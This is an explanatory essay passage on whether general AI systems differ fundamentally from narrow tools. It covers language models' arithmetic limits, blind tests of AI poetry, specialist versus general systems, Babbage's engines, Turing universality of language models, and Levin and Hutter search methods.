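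Writing out steps before answering helps only a model that can follow its own steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned first, because it kept writing until it reached the token limit.

A larger model may also have limits that its successors don't share. Patil and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to work step by step through sums such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. The researchers call this a hard architectural constraint, which seems too strong now that newer language models reliably multiply 20-digit numbers. That involves hundreds of single-digit products if they use the school method.

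In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Their mistakes tended to come from carrying wrongly in borderline columns or shifting one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Gemini did far better when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made some mistakes because it didn't run a program or miscopied the result.

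A language model with a calculator can be nearly as accurate as the calculator, but it also has to do the user's part of the job, and it isn't guaranteed to do that part correctly.

### Arithmetic and mathematics are different skills

AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics in the same months that leading models were still getting some long sums wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had guided the approach, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him that month as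 saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Three days after that release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of a conjecture about arithmetic, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, dates from the 1970s. It implies that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Bolton and colleagues, who mainly study multiplication errors, also mention AI solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

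OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

This combination is possible because arithmetic and proof make different demands, even though people learn arithmetic first and build mathematics on top of it. Adding 1,000-digit numbers requires a model to repeat an easy step 1,000 times without a slip, and it gets no warning when it makes one. Proving a theorem requires ideas about what to try, and a failed attempt only wastes time. When a model writes its proof in Lean, the checker rejects every invalid step, so the model can make many mistakes and still end up with a correct proof. Plenty of good mathematicians are mediocre at mental arithmetic, perhaps for similar reasons.

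Skill at arithmetic is a poor guide to broader mathematical ability. A pocket calculator adds perfectly but cannot prove anything, while Claude can help with proofs and may still get a long sum wrong.

### Blind tests of AI poetry

Most later work builds on a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and poems ChatGPT 3.5 had written in their styles. Readers correctly judged whether a person or the AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher overall. Few of these readers were experts. Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from an AI.

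Later studies have tried better models and more qualified readers. *Creating a digital poet*, a paper from February 2026, describes a language model that writes under the name Naomi Efron. After a workshop with the model, the researchers had it write 30 poems and chose 18, partly to remove near-duplicates. They mixed these with 20 poems by established poets and gave six poems to each of 50 readers, who were humanities students and graduates. The readers labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human. With only 150 judgements of each kind, the study could have missed a modest real difference. The near-duplicates also suggest that a model might write convincing single poems but repeat itself over a whole book, which a reader who sees only three of its poems would not notice.

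*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) describes a test with 16 readers who knew English poetry and AI writing. They recognised about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets and stresses that 30 of the AI poems were never detected. Those 30 poems are weaker evidence than this suggests, because the readers made only 320 judgements on 180 poems, fewer than two per poem, so dozens of AI poems would escape detection by luck alone. Still, even these knowledgeable readers did no better than chance.

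Readers with literary training may notice more in some settings. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked the poems in 40 sets of three by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one human poem, one ordinary GPT-5.2 poem and one GPT-5.2 poem written with extra guidance on form. The rankings of the three kinds differed by more than chance would explain, though the readers agreed only moderately. On a stylistic measure of syntactic connection, poems by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 0.36, compared with 0.21 for human poems, and guidance lowered the models' score to 0.25.

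Perhaps the most impressive result concerns prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by language models and by writers with graduate training, all imitating particular published authors. Three readers with a Master of Fine Arts (the standard American degree in creative writing) and about 20 general readers chose the better passage in each pair without knowing which was human. Readers with this degree clearly preferred the human passages when the models had only received instructions and examples, but they preferred the model's passages when it had been trained further on one author's books. Experts' earlier dislike of AI writing may therefore have been a dislike of chatbots' default style, which further training can change. It is less clear whether this would also work for poetry, since a poet's collected works are often much shorter than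 a novelist's.

### What a preference test can show

If readers cannot tell AI poems from human ones, that is good evidence that the model can write poems like the human ones in that test. It is weaker evidence that either group is good, since two dull poems are also hard to tell apart. Readers may prefer the AI poems only because they are easier to understand at first reading, as Porter and Machery suspected. Most of these tests also use short, anonymous poems, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could develop its own style over many years or write something that changed how other poets write.

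Ratings are also linked to what readers believe about authorship. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that Czech readers rated AI poems about as highly as human ones, or higher. But for imagination, they gave an average of 1.6 to poems they believed were by AI and 2.5 to poems they believed were by humans. This could be prejudice, or readers may have guessed "AI" whenever a poem seemed unimaginative. Hiding the author's identity does not rule out prejudice if readers know that some of the poems are by machines and guess as they read.

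Despite these limits, the studies show that AI systems can already write verse that educated readers regularly take for the work of published poets. This is enough to reject the version of the calculator argument in which poetry means verse of that kind. The studies can't show whether AI systems can write great poetry, and a test that could would be hard to design, because critics and readers often take decades to agree on which poems are great.

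### Does authentic poetry need inner experience?

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks a machine could pass every such test and still not be an authentic poet. His *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* begins with abilities that people define by what they achieve. A six-legged robot that gets around on its legs really walks, and a program that studies the board and finds winning moves really plays chess. He compares these abilities to a shoe, which we judge by how well it does its job. A footprint is different because it matters what made it.

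Holyoak likens a poem to a footprint, a trace that one conscious mind leaves on another. He thinks authentic poems ultimately come from inner experience, and he sees no apparent way for AI to acquire it. He admits that nobody has a satisfactory theory of consciousness and calls himself officially agnostic, but he thinks the balance of evidence is against AI having inner experience. One of his reasons is that complexity alone is unlikely to produce consciousness. The internet is probably more complex than a frog's brain, yet he would bet on the frog to have an inner life.

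The usual reply is that this objection concerns where a poem comes from, not whether a machine can produce one. Holyoak could accept most of that reply. He grants that AI may create works that give people pleasure, and asks separately whether its poems, judged only as texts, could ever be mistaken for great human ones. His position is therefore compatible with all the studies above, and is close to Jefferson's demand in 1949 for a sonnet that came from thoughts and emotions the machine had felt.

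The reply does not answer Holyoak's other suggestion, that a writer without inner experience lacks what is most needed to appreciate poetry and so might be poor at choosing its own best lines. People can test this claim, because it is about ability. Holyoak had some evidence for it, since his article adapts a book from 2019, when poetry programs usually produced a lot of rubbish and a person had to pick out the occasional good passage. But Porter and Machery used the first poems that ChatGPT produced, without choosing the best, and their readers still could not tell them from human poems. Inner experience therefore seems unnecessary for competent verse, though it could still be necessary for the best poetry if great poets find things to say by noticing what they feel.

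How much a poem's source should matter depends partly on what the reader wants from it. Someone who reads an elegy to share another person's grief loses something if nobody was grieving, even if every word is the same, but someone who reads it for its rhythm and images may lose nothing. Sums are different, because 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59 whoever or whatever worked it out.

### General systems against specialists

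General-purpose AI systems don't beat narrow tools at arithmetic. A cheap calculator gives its answer almost instantly and uses very little power, while a language model may need thousands of tokens. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a specialized neural network with only 321 parameters that multiplied exactly at every length tested, up to 2,467 digits. Its designers based the network on the layout of long multiplication.

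Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, shows the benefits and drawbacks of specialising. It uses a small general model with extra training in written arithmetic. Ordinary software shows the model three cells of a worksheet at a time, and the model supplies the next digit and carry. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so Mohsenvand could test them all and prove that the model's steps are right for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software is correct. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee when each step may depend on all the earlier ones, as when a chatbot writes out its reasoning. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison. But an early version of the training cut the model's score on following instructions by 16 points, and the final conversational version still lost about 6 points on school word problems.

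Chess engines are probably the clearest case of narrow tools keeping a lead over general-purpose systems. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and an engine on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models on Google's Kaggle platform. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Newer models may well be much stronger, but an engine can examine millions of positions per second, an advantage that would be hard to match by choosing moves through written reasoning.

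In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within a year. Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the new problems in ordinary language, worked within the pupils' time limits, and solved five of the six, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. These results show that a specialised system's lead can be brief even in a technical field, but they are not a pure test of generality, because the problems were different and the general models had a further year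 of progress behind them.

Specialised systems such as AlphaFold still seem better suited than chatbots to predicting protein structures. They learn from a large archive of structures that biologists have measured, and output the positions of thousands of atoms. A chatbot can discuss the result or run the program, but a biologist would have little reason to ask it for the coordinates directly. Whether this shows a narrow system outperforming general ones depends on the definition of "general-purpose", a label Bengio and colleagues apply to AlphaFold 3.

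In the most recent contests, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

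No specialised controller took part in that test, so it shows the range of the models' abilities but not that they beat a specialist. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 language models held the top two places in a separate index of robot-control systems, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. It adds that robots are still slow, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and the smartest systems cost the most. On real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts over 16 tasks, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model was also the first to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by other systems.

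In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, a specialised controller called Paimon beat four leading general models at physical jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The general models did better than specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it with both hands after someone told it to hold the handles.

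Many practical systems combine a general model with a specialist tool. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. This is similar to a chatbot using a calculator to do a sum. Such combinations make it harder to compare general systems with specialist ones, because part of the general system's success is due to the specialist tool.

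## Does being able to run any program set a machine apart from a narrow tool?

A machine is computationally universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary pocket calculator fails this test because its owner can't give it a new program. A laptop passes, if we ignore the limit on its memory. This test, from the theory of computation, is sharper than counting the jobs a machine can do, which doesn't settle where narrow tools end. Contests between general systems and specialists don't settle that either, because they can show only which does a job better.

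### Babbage's two engines

In the first half of the 19th century, Charles Babbage designed both narrow and general-purpose machines. The Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea described them in French, and Ada Lovelace translated his account and added long notes.

The first machine, the Difference Engine, made mathematical tables by repeated addition. Menabrea and Lovelace, in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, explain the method with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. A machine that starts with 9, 5 and 2 can add 2 to 5 to get the next gap, 7, and then add 7 to 9 to get the next square, 16. It can continue indefinitely without multiplying. With seven columns of discs, the engine could tabulate any formula with powers up to x^6. But it could "do nothing but add", as Lovelace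 put it in *Notes by the Translator*, and any other calculation had to be turned into additions first.

The second machine, the Analytical Engine, took its instructions from punched cards, an idea Babbage borrowed from the Jacquard loom. Some cards specified the operation to perform, and others specified which columns of numbers to use. The machine could repeat a group of cards, so three operation cards replaced 330 in one of Lovelace's examples. It could also choose its next step based on an intermediate result. The user could give it a different job just by changing the cards. The unfinished design would count as universal today if its memory were unlimited.

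Premise 2 of the calculator argument depends on what counts as an improvement, as Babbage's two engines illustrate. Extra columns would only have let the Difference Engine handle longer formulas. But Babbage thought of the Analytical Engine while considering what his first machine could not do, and he designed it with similar discs and wheels. Lovelace would still have called it a new invention, since she wrote that the Analytical Engine "does not occupy common ground with mere 'calculating machines'".

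She also thought that the engine might work on things other than numbers. If people could express the relations between pitched sounds in a suitable form, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". In a later note she wrote that the engine originates nothing and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a remark that Hartree quoted in 1949. The two remarks are compatible because the engine could compose only by following rules that a person had put on the cards, so any originality would be the person's. Just before the second remark, Lovelace warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, and in the same passage she warned that people who find they have overrated something new tend to undervalue it next.

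How her limit applies to language models is less clear. Somebody had to know a method before they could punch it onto cards, but Claude's developers didn't know how it would add or rhyme, and researchers have only partly worked this out since. Her remark could still hold if ordering the training counts as ordering what the model does, but we then learn little from it about what a trained model can do, because people can order training without knowing what will come of it.

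### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

In 1936, before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing defined exactly what it means to run a program. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine's program is the complete list of these rules.

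The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the rules for a machine that adds. The machine represents each number n by n + 1 ones, so the tape for 3 + 4 initially holds four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, moves right until it reaches the zero, and changes that to a one. It then returns to the start of the row and erases one more, leaving eight ones, which represent 7. This machine has four working states and can only add, so it is as narrow as the Difference Engine.

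A universal Turing machine also has fixed rules, but they make it read a description of another machine from its tape and do what that machine would do. It adds when its tape holds the adder's rules and plays chess when its tape holds a chess program. One known universal machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so its table of rules has 30 entries.

The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without mistakes, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow it with only paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church defined the idea in very different ways, and their definitions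 turned out to cover the same functions, which is one reason to believe the thesis. Most people think it can't be proved, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but the philosopher Saul Kripke has argued that it can.

The Church-Turing thesis is about methods that need no insight, so it does not imply that a machine can do everything a mind can do. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the belief that it does imply this the Church-Turing fallacy, and it is an easy mistake to make. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes his astonishment at finding that his own entry on AI in a new encyclopedia contained the claim that computers "can reproduce mental processes" if the thesis is correct.

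The thesis also leaves open whether any program writes good poems. A program can reproduce any existing poem by storing the words and printing them. A program that writes new poems is much harder to find, but ChatGPT ran on ordinary computers and wrote verse that Porter and Machery's readers mistook for human work, so programs for competent verse exist. Turing worried in 1951 about how to find the right program. Universality helps little with that, although a universal machine could in principle try every possible program in turn.

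### How a language model can run any program

Running on a universal computer does little to set a language model apart, since a phone's calculator app runs on one too. A more interesting question is whether a model can itself run any program just by reading and writing text. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that one model can.

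The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that dates from 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

For example, suppose the string is abCd, where the capital letter marks a position, and the system reads two letters at a time. If neither letter is a capital, it copies the first to the end unchanged. If the second is a capital, it copies the first to the end as a capital. If the first is a capital, it copies it to the end in lower case. Three steps give

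abCd → bCda → CdaB → daBc

The capital has moved from c to b, one place to the left if we think of the letters as a ring. A Turing machine's head moves left in the same way. Moving right takes many more rules and steps, because the capital has to get there by travelling left around the ring. Schuurmans and colleagues showed that a Lag system can still imitate any Turing machine. They needed 2,027 rules and 262 symbols to imitate the universal machine with 15 states.

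They then wrote all the rules into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each step the model received this prompt and the next two symbols of the string, and output one or two symbols, which were added to the end of the string. The process then moved along by one symbol. Since the prompt never changed, only 2,027 different cases could come up. The researchers tested them all with the model's randomness turned off, and the model applied every rule correctly. It can therefore run any program in this way, including ones nobody has tested on it.

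The result is less impressive given that Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model, which is only a table for predicting a symbol from the three before it, could do the same job. The process does need a way to make the string longer. If every reply were a single symbol, the string would stay the same length and the system would not be universal. Just 16 of the 2,027 rules lengthen the string, by adding two symbols.

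The model needs outside software to do this. A chatbot normally writes each token directly after the text it has just read, but here the software has to add the reply to the end of a string that may be far longer than the model can read at once. The software follows the same routine whatever the symbols are, except that it stops when the program ends, so it seems wrong to say that it does the computing. It provides the memory, much as a sheet of paper does for a person doing a long sum.

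### Untrained networks can do it too

Schuurmans and colleagues ended with what they called an extreme conjecture, that a language model is almost certainly universal before any training. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, support this with tests of small networks. They first repeated the earlier proof with a Llama 4 model, because outsiders can no longer check the Gemini result but can download Llama's weights. This version needed 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using feedback on the rules the model got wrong.

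They then took networks with random weights and left them untrained. Such a network can't follow a written prompt because it hasn't learned any language, so the researchers trained two helper networks to produce a codebook. An encoder turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns lists of numbers back into symbols. They adjusted these helpers until the random network gave the right output for all 1,857 rules. The researchers tried three types of network, with 30 random starting points. With lists of 64 numbers, they found a working codebook every time.

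The codebook clearly contributes to the result. The network's weights were set at random and never changed, so it has no information about the rules. Everything specific to the rules must therefore have come from the helpers, which were trained on the complete set. They had ample capacity to store this information. A codebook holds 16,000 numbers, 64 for each of 250 symbols (including one that marks the end of a reply), and it has to determine the answer in only 1,857 cases.

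But the codebook probably can't do all the computation. The encoder handles one symbol at a time, and each rule depends on two, so the random network has to combine them. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that each type of network had a minimum size, below which the method did not work reliably. So the network must contribute at least a sufficiently complicated way of mixing its inputs.

Lewandowski and colleagues could also point out that the Llama model got the same kind of help, because its prompt listed all the rules. And the codebook has to be found only once. It then works for every program, and the user changes only the string. This makes it more like the design of a computer's instruction set than the solution to a particular problem. Still, it seems a little misleading to say that an untrained network "is" a universal computer, when it becomes one only with a codebook that took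 training to find. It would be more cautious to say that random networks are good enough to use as parts of a universal computer.

### What training adds

On either description, universality can't separate a poet from a source of gibberish. An untrained network asked for a sonnet will return random tokens, however many codebooks exist for it. Similarly, a person who has never written a good line of verse can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, given a pencil, enough paper and the ability to follow simple instructions.

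Lewandowski and colleagues agree that training makes an enormous practical difference. They say it adds programmability, which they define as the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. A trained model will write a sonnet if someone asks for one in plain English. To get a sonnet from an untrained network, someone would have to find a codebook and then a string that encodes a whole sonnet-writing program. They therefore see training mainly as a way to give people access, through ordinary language, to computing power the network already had.

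This is a helpful way to think about some improvements in AI. When a model does better after someone tells it to work step by step, its weights haven't changed, so the ability was in some sense already present. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a language model's failures at planning or reasoning are not due to its inherent computational limits. Some prompt exists for any computable behaviour, they say, so the failures can in principle be attributed to the prompt. This takes the idea too far, because the same reasoning would blame the input when an untrained network outputs nonsense.

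The missing prompt may also have to contain the whole method. GPT-4 was very bad at four-digit multiplication. If it was universal, as Schuurmans and colleagues expect of nearly all large language models, someone could have made it multiply perfectly by giving it the rules of a Lag system and a multiplication program. But the user would then have supplied the method, and the model would have looked up rules. Universality has almost no bearing on what a model does when the method is not in the prompt, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it can multiply or write a poem.

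Programmability is closer to what people care about, but it comes in degrees. Some prompts are harder to find than others, and a model can be easy to program for verse but hard to program for exact calculation, as the automated search for Llama's prompt suggests. These proofs concern the threshold for universality, which a table of 2,027 rules can cross. They are not evidence that general intelligence has a similar threshold of its own, as some people think it does.

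### Unlimited memory, no errors and unlimited time

Strictly speaking, no real machine is universal, because the definition assumes unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions might need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. This limit applies to laptops as much as to language models. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but in these proofs it reads just the prompt and two symbols, and the string can be as long as storage allows.

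The assumption that the model makes no errors matters more. A Lag system has no way to detect a wrong symbol, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. Turning off the model's randomness makes the proof valid, but in normal use, where randomness is usually on, a chatbot may make a mistake at step 900,000 that it didn't make in testing.

A program could easily need that many steps, because the method is extremely slow. When the string has n symbols, imitating one move of the Turing machine's head to the left takes 2n steps, but one move to the right usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right usually takes 980,400. At one reply per second, the model would need more than 11 days to move the head one square to the right. If it made a mistake once in a million steps on average, it would have a 38% chance of finishing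 that move without a mistake.

Nobody would use a language model this way for practical work, and Schuurmans and colleagues don't suggest it. A chatbot that has to follow a long procedure exactly can write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it, as Gemini did with long sums. The computer was already universal, and the model helps because it can often work out which program to write.

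## Can a general intelligence find the answer to every question that has one?

Step 8 of the reply to the calculator argument is that a general intelligence can find the answer to any question that has one. This is close to trivial on some readings of "has one" and false on others. Knowing that some program would answer a question is also much less useful than knowing which program it is.

### What "has an answer" can mean

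Someone who says that a question has an answer may mean that:

- a correct answer exists, whether or not anyone could ever know it
- some program would print the correct answer
- a person or a computer could check the correct answer after coming across it
- someone could work out the correct answer from the available information, with a realistic amount of time and memory.

If an answer only has to exist, step 8 is false. Suppose someone asks whether a certain Roman baker sneezed on the morning of his tenth birthday. Either he did or he didn't, but no record survives, so no amount of intelligence would reveal which.

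If a question counts as answerable whenever some program prints its answer, almost every question that has an answer qualifies. For a yes-or-no question, one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies similar reasoning to whole conversations. Aaronson assumes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a person's next reply beside each. If the person were a great poet, the replies would include sonnets. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that looks up the replies exists in the mathematical sense. Aaronson concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to computers passing the Turing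 test, it has nothing to do with which functions are computable.

Even having the right program may not be enough to know the answer. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Aaronson points out that anyone could write a program guaranteed to find the next prime after it, but mathematicians would not have called that next prime "known".

Step 8 is most plausible if having an answer means having one that someone could check. A machine with unlimited time would then be sure to find the right answer by trying every possible one, but it would need no intelligence.

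In practice, people mostly care about what someone could work out with realistic resources. If that someone is the general intelligence itself, step 8 means only that it can work out whatever it can work out. Nobody has shown the more interesting claim that whenever a practical method exists, a general intelligence could find it in a realistic time. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for passing Turing's test might exist even though finding it would take an impossible amount of computation.

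### The best case for the claim

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, has probably made the best general argument. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he says that a program on a general-purpose computer could emulate everything the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. A scientist's brain is a physical object, so a computer that emulated the scientist could find any answer the scientist could.

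Some people reject the premise about physics, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that no computer could reproduce mathematical insight. If the premise is right, machines can in principle match anything people can do. But the argument doesn't cover questions that people can't answer. The strongest support for step 8 on those questions is a method that will find any answer a computer can check.

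### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published this method in 1973. It suits problems such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding them takes some work, but anyone can check 89 and 97 with one multiplication.

Universal search runs every possible program and checks what each one outputs. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all get equal time. A program p gets a 2^(−l(p)) share of the time, where l(p) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The shares never add up to more than 1, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another.

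*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of the search for an ordinary computer. It starts with a budget of two steps, divides the budget among the shortest programs, and checks any outputs. If none is correct, it doubles the budget and starts again. All the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so the repetition less than doubles the work.

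Suppose that p is a program that solves the problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives this upper limit on the time that universal search needs:

2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

This is because p gets about one step in every 2^l(p). Nobody has to know what p is, and the limit holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one. The factor 2^l(p) doesn't depend on how large the numbers in the problem are, so theorists call the method optimal, meaning that no other method is faster by more than a constant factor.

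The constant factor can be enormous. Suppose that the solving program is 100 bits long, which is about 13 characters of ordinary text, and needs a million steps, including the check. The limit is then

2^100 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 steps

At 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, that would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the time.

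But knowledge reduces the time just as quickly. If someone already knew half of the program, the search would need to find only the other 50 bits, and the same computer would finish in about 19 minutes. Chedid recalls that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, argued that machines could not solve problems as people do if they started from scratch each time. Solomonoff wanted them to store their solutions and build new programs out of short references to old ones. Stored solutions help only with problems that resemble those already solved, as the no free lunch theorem suggests, but a good stock of them could save nearly all the work.

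Universal search also can't detect that an answer doesn't exist. If someone uses it to look for two factors of a prime number, both greater than 1, it will run forever.

### Hutter's method for well-defined problems

Levin's method is useful only if answers can be checked quickly, and for some problems they can't. One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers). As far as he knew, checking the product takes about as long as calculating it. He therefore designed a method that checks programs instead of answers, by looking for a mathematical proof that a program is right for every input.

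The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct. Given an input x, the method then runs three processes at once:

- A tenth of the computing time goes on listing all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the specified output and never exceeds a stated time limit, the process adds p and its limit to a list.
- Another tenth goes on calculating the time limits of the listed programs for the input x, and keeping track of the lowest.
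- The other 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 t_p(x) + d_p time_tp(x) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. Here t_p(x) is the proven time limit of p for the input x, and time_tp(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The numbers d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

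The school method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Suppose a faster method exists, with a time limit proportional to n² log n, and somebody could in principle prove it works. For large enough matrices, Hutter's method would then already take at most about five times that limit, even though nobody knows the faster method.

"Large enough" is the problem, because of c_p. If the shortest suitable proof is l bits long, then

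c_p = 40 × 2^(l+1) × O(l²)

where O(l²) stands for a quantity that grows no faster than the square of l. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, gives a factor of 2^1001, or about 2 × 10^301. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous". He points out that a user who had many inputs for the same problem would pay this cost only once, and he suggests replacing the blind listing of proofs with something cleverer.

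Chedid claims to have replaced the exponential search time with one that grows like l², where l is the proof's length in bits, but this seems to be a mistake. His version can't read a whole l-bit proof until its budget reaches about l × 2^l steps, so the search time is still exponential. He misses this by assuming that the search ends within the time limit of the program it is looking for.

Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines. Even if each line contained only one bit of information, a blind search through all proofs of that length would have to consider 2^17,000,000 candidates. Claude must therefore have used a far more selective method, though it had no guarantee of success.

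### Is "write a good poem" a well-defined problem?

Hutter says that for "poorly specified problems" his theorem "does not help at all". Some of the requirements for a poem are easy to specify. A program could check that a text has fourteen lines, follows a rhyme scheme and scans according to a dictionary of stresses. Universal search would eventually find a text that passed, but the text would probably be dull or meaningless, because the search spends most of its time on short programs, which tend to produce repetitive output.

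It is harder to specify what makes a poem good. One could call a poem good if most of a certain panel of readers would rate it highly. This is a test of a kind, but the panel would have to read an astronomical number of drafts. A program that predicted the panel's ratings would be faster and would make the problem well-defined, but the problem would be different, because a text could score well by exploiting the program's mistakes.

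A poet might object to any specification written in advance, because original poems sometimes change what readers think is good. Deutsch (2019) argues similarly in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that the search for understanding has no predetermined objective, because people create and improve their objectives as they search.

Language models nevertheless write competent verse without a formal specification, because they learned from examples. The lack of a specification limits Hutter's method, but not necessarily machines in general.

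### Questions that defeat any single method

The halting problem is the best-known limit on what programs can do. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Some cases are easy, but no program can get every case right.

Suppose a general intelligence runs as a program called G. A programmer writes another program, D, which runs G on the question "Will D ever stop?" and then does the opposite of whatever G answers. If G answers "yes", D runs for ever, and if G answers "no", D stops, so either answer would be wrong. If G never answers, D waits for ever, so the correct answer is "no", but G hasn't given it.

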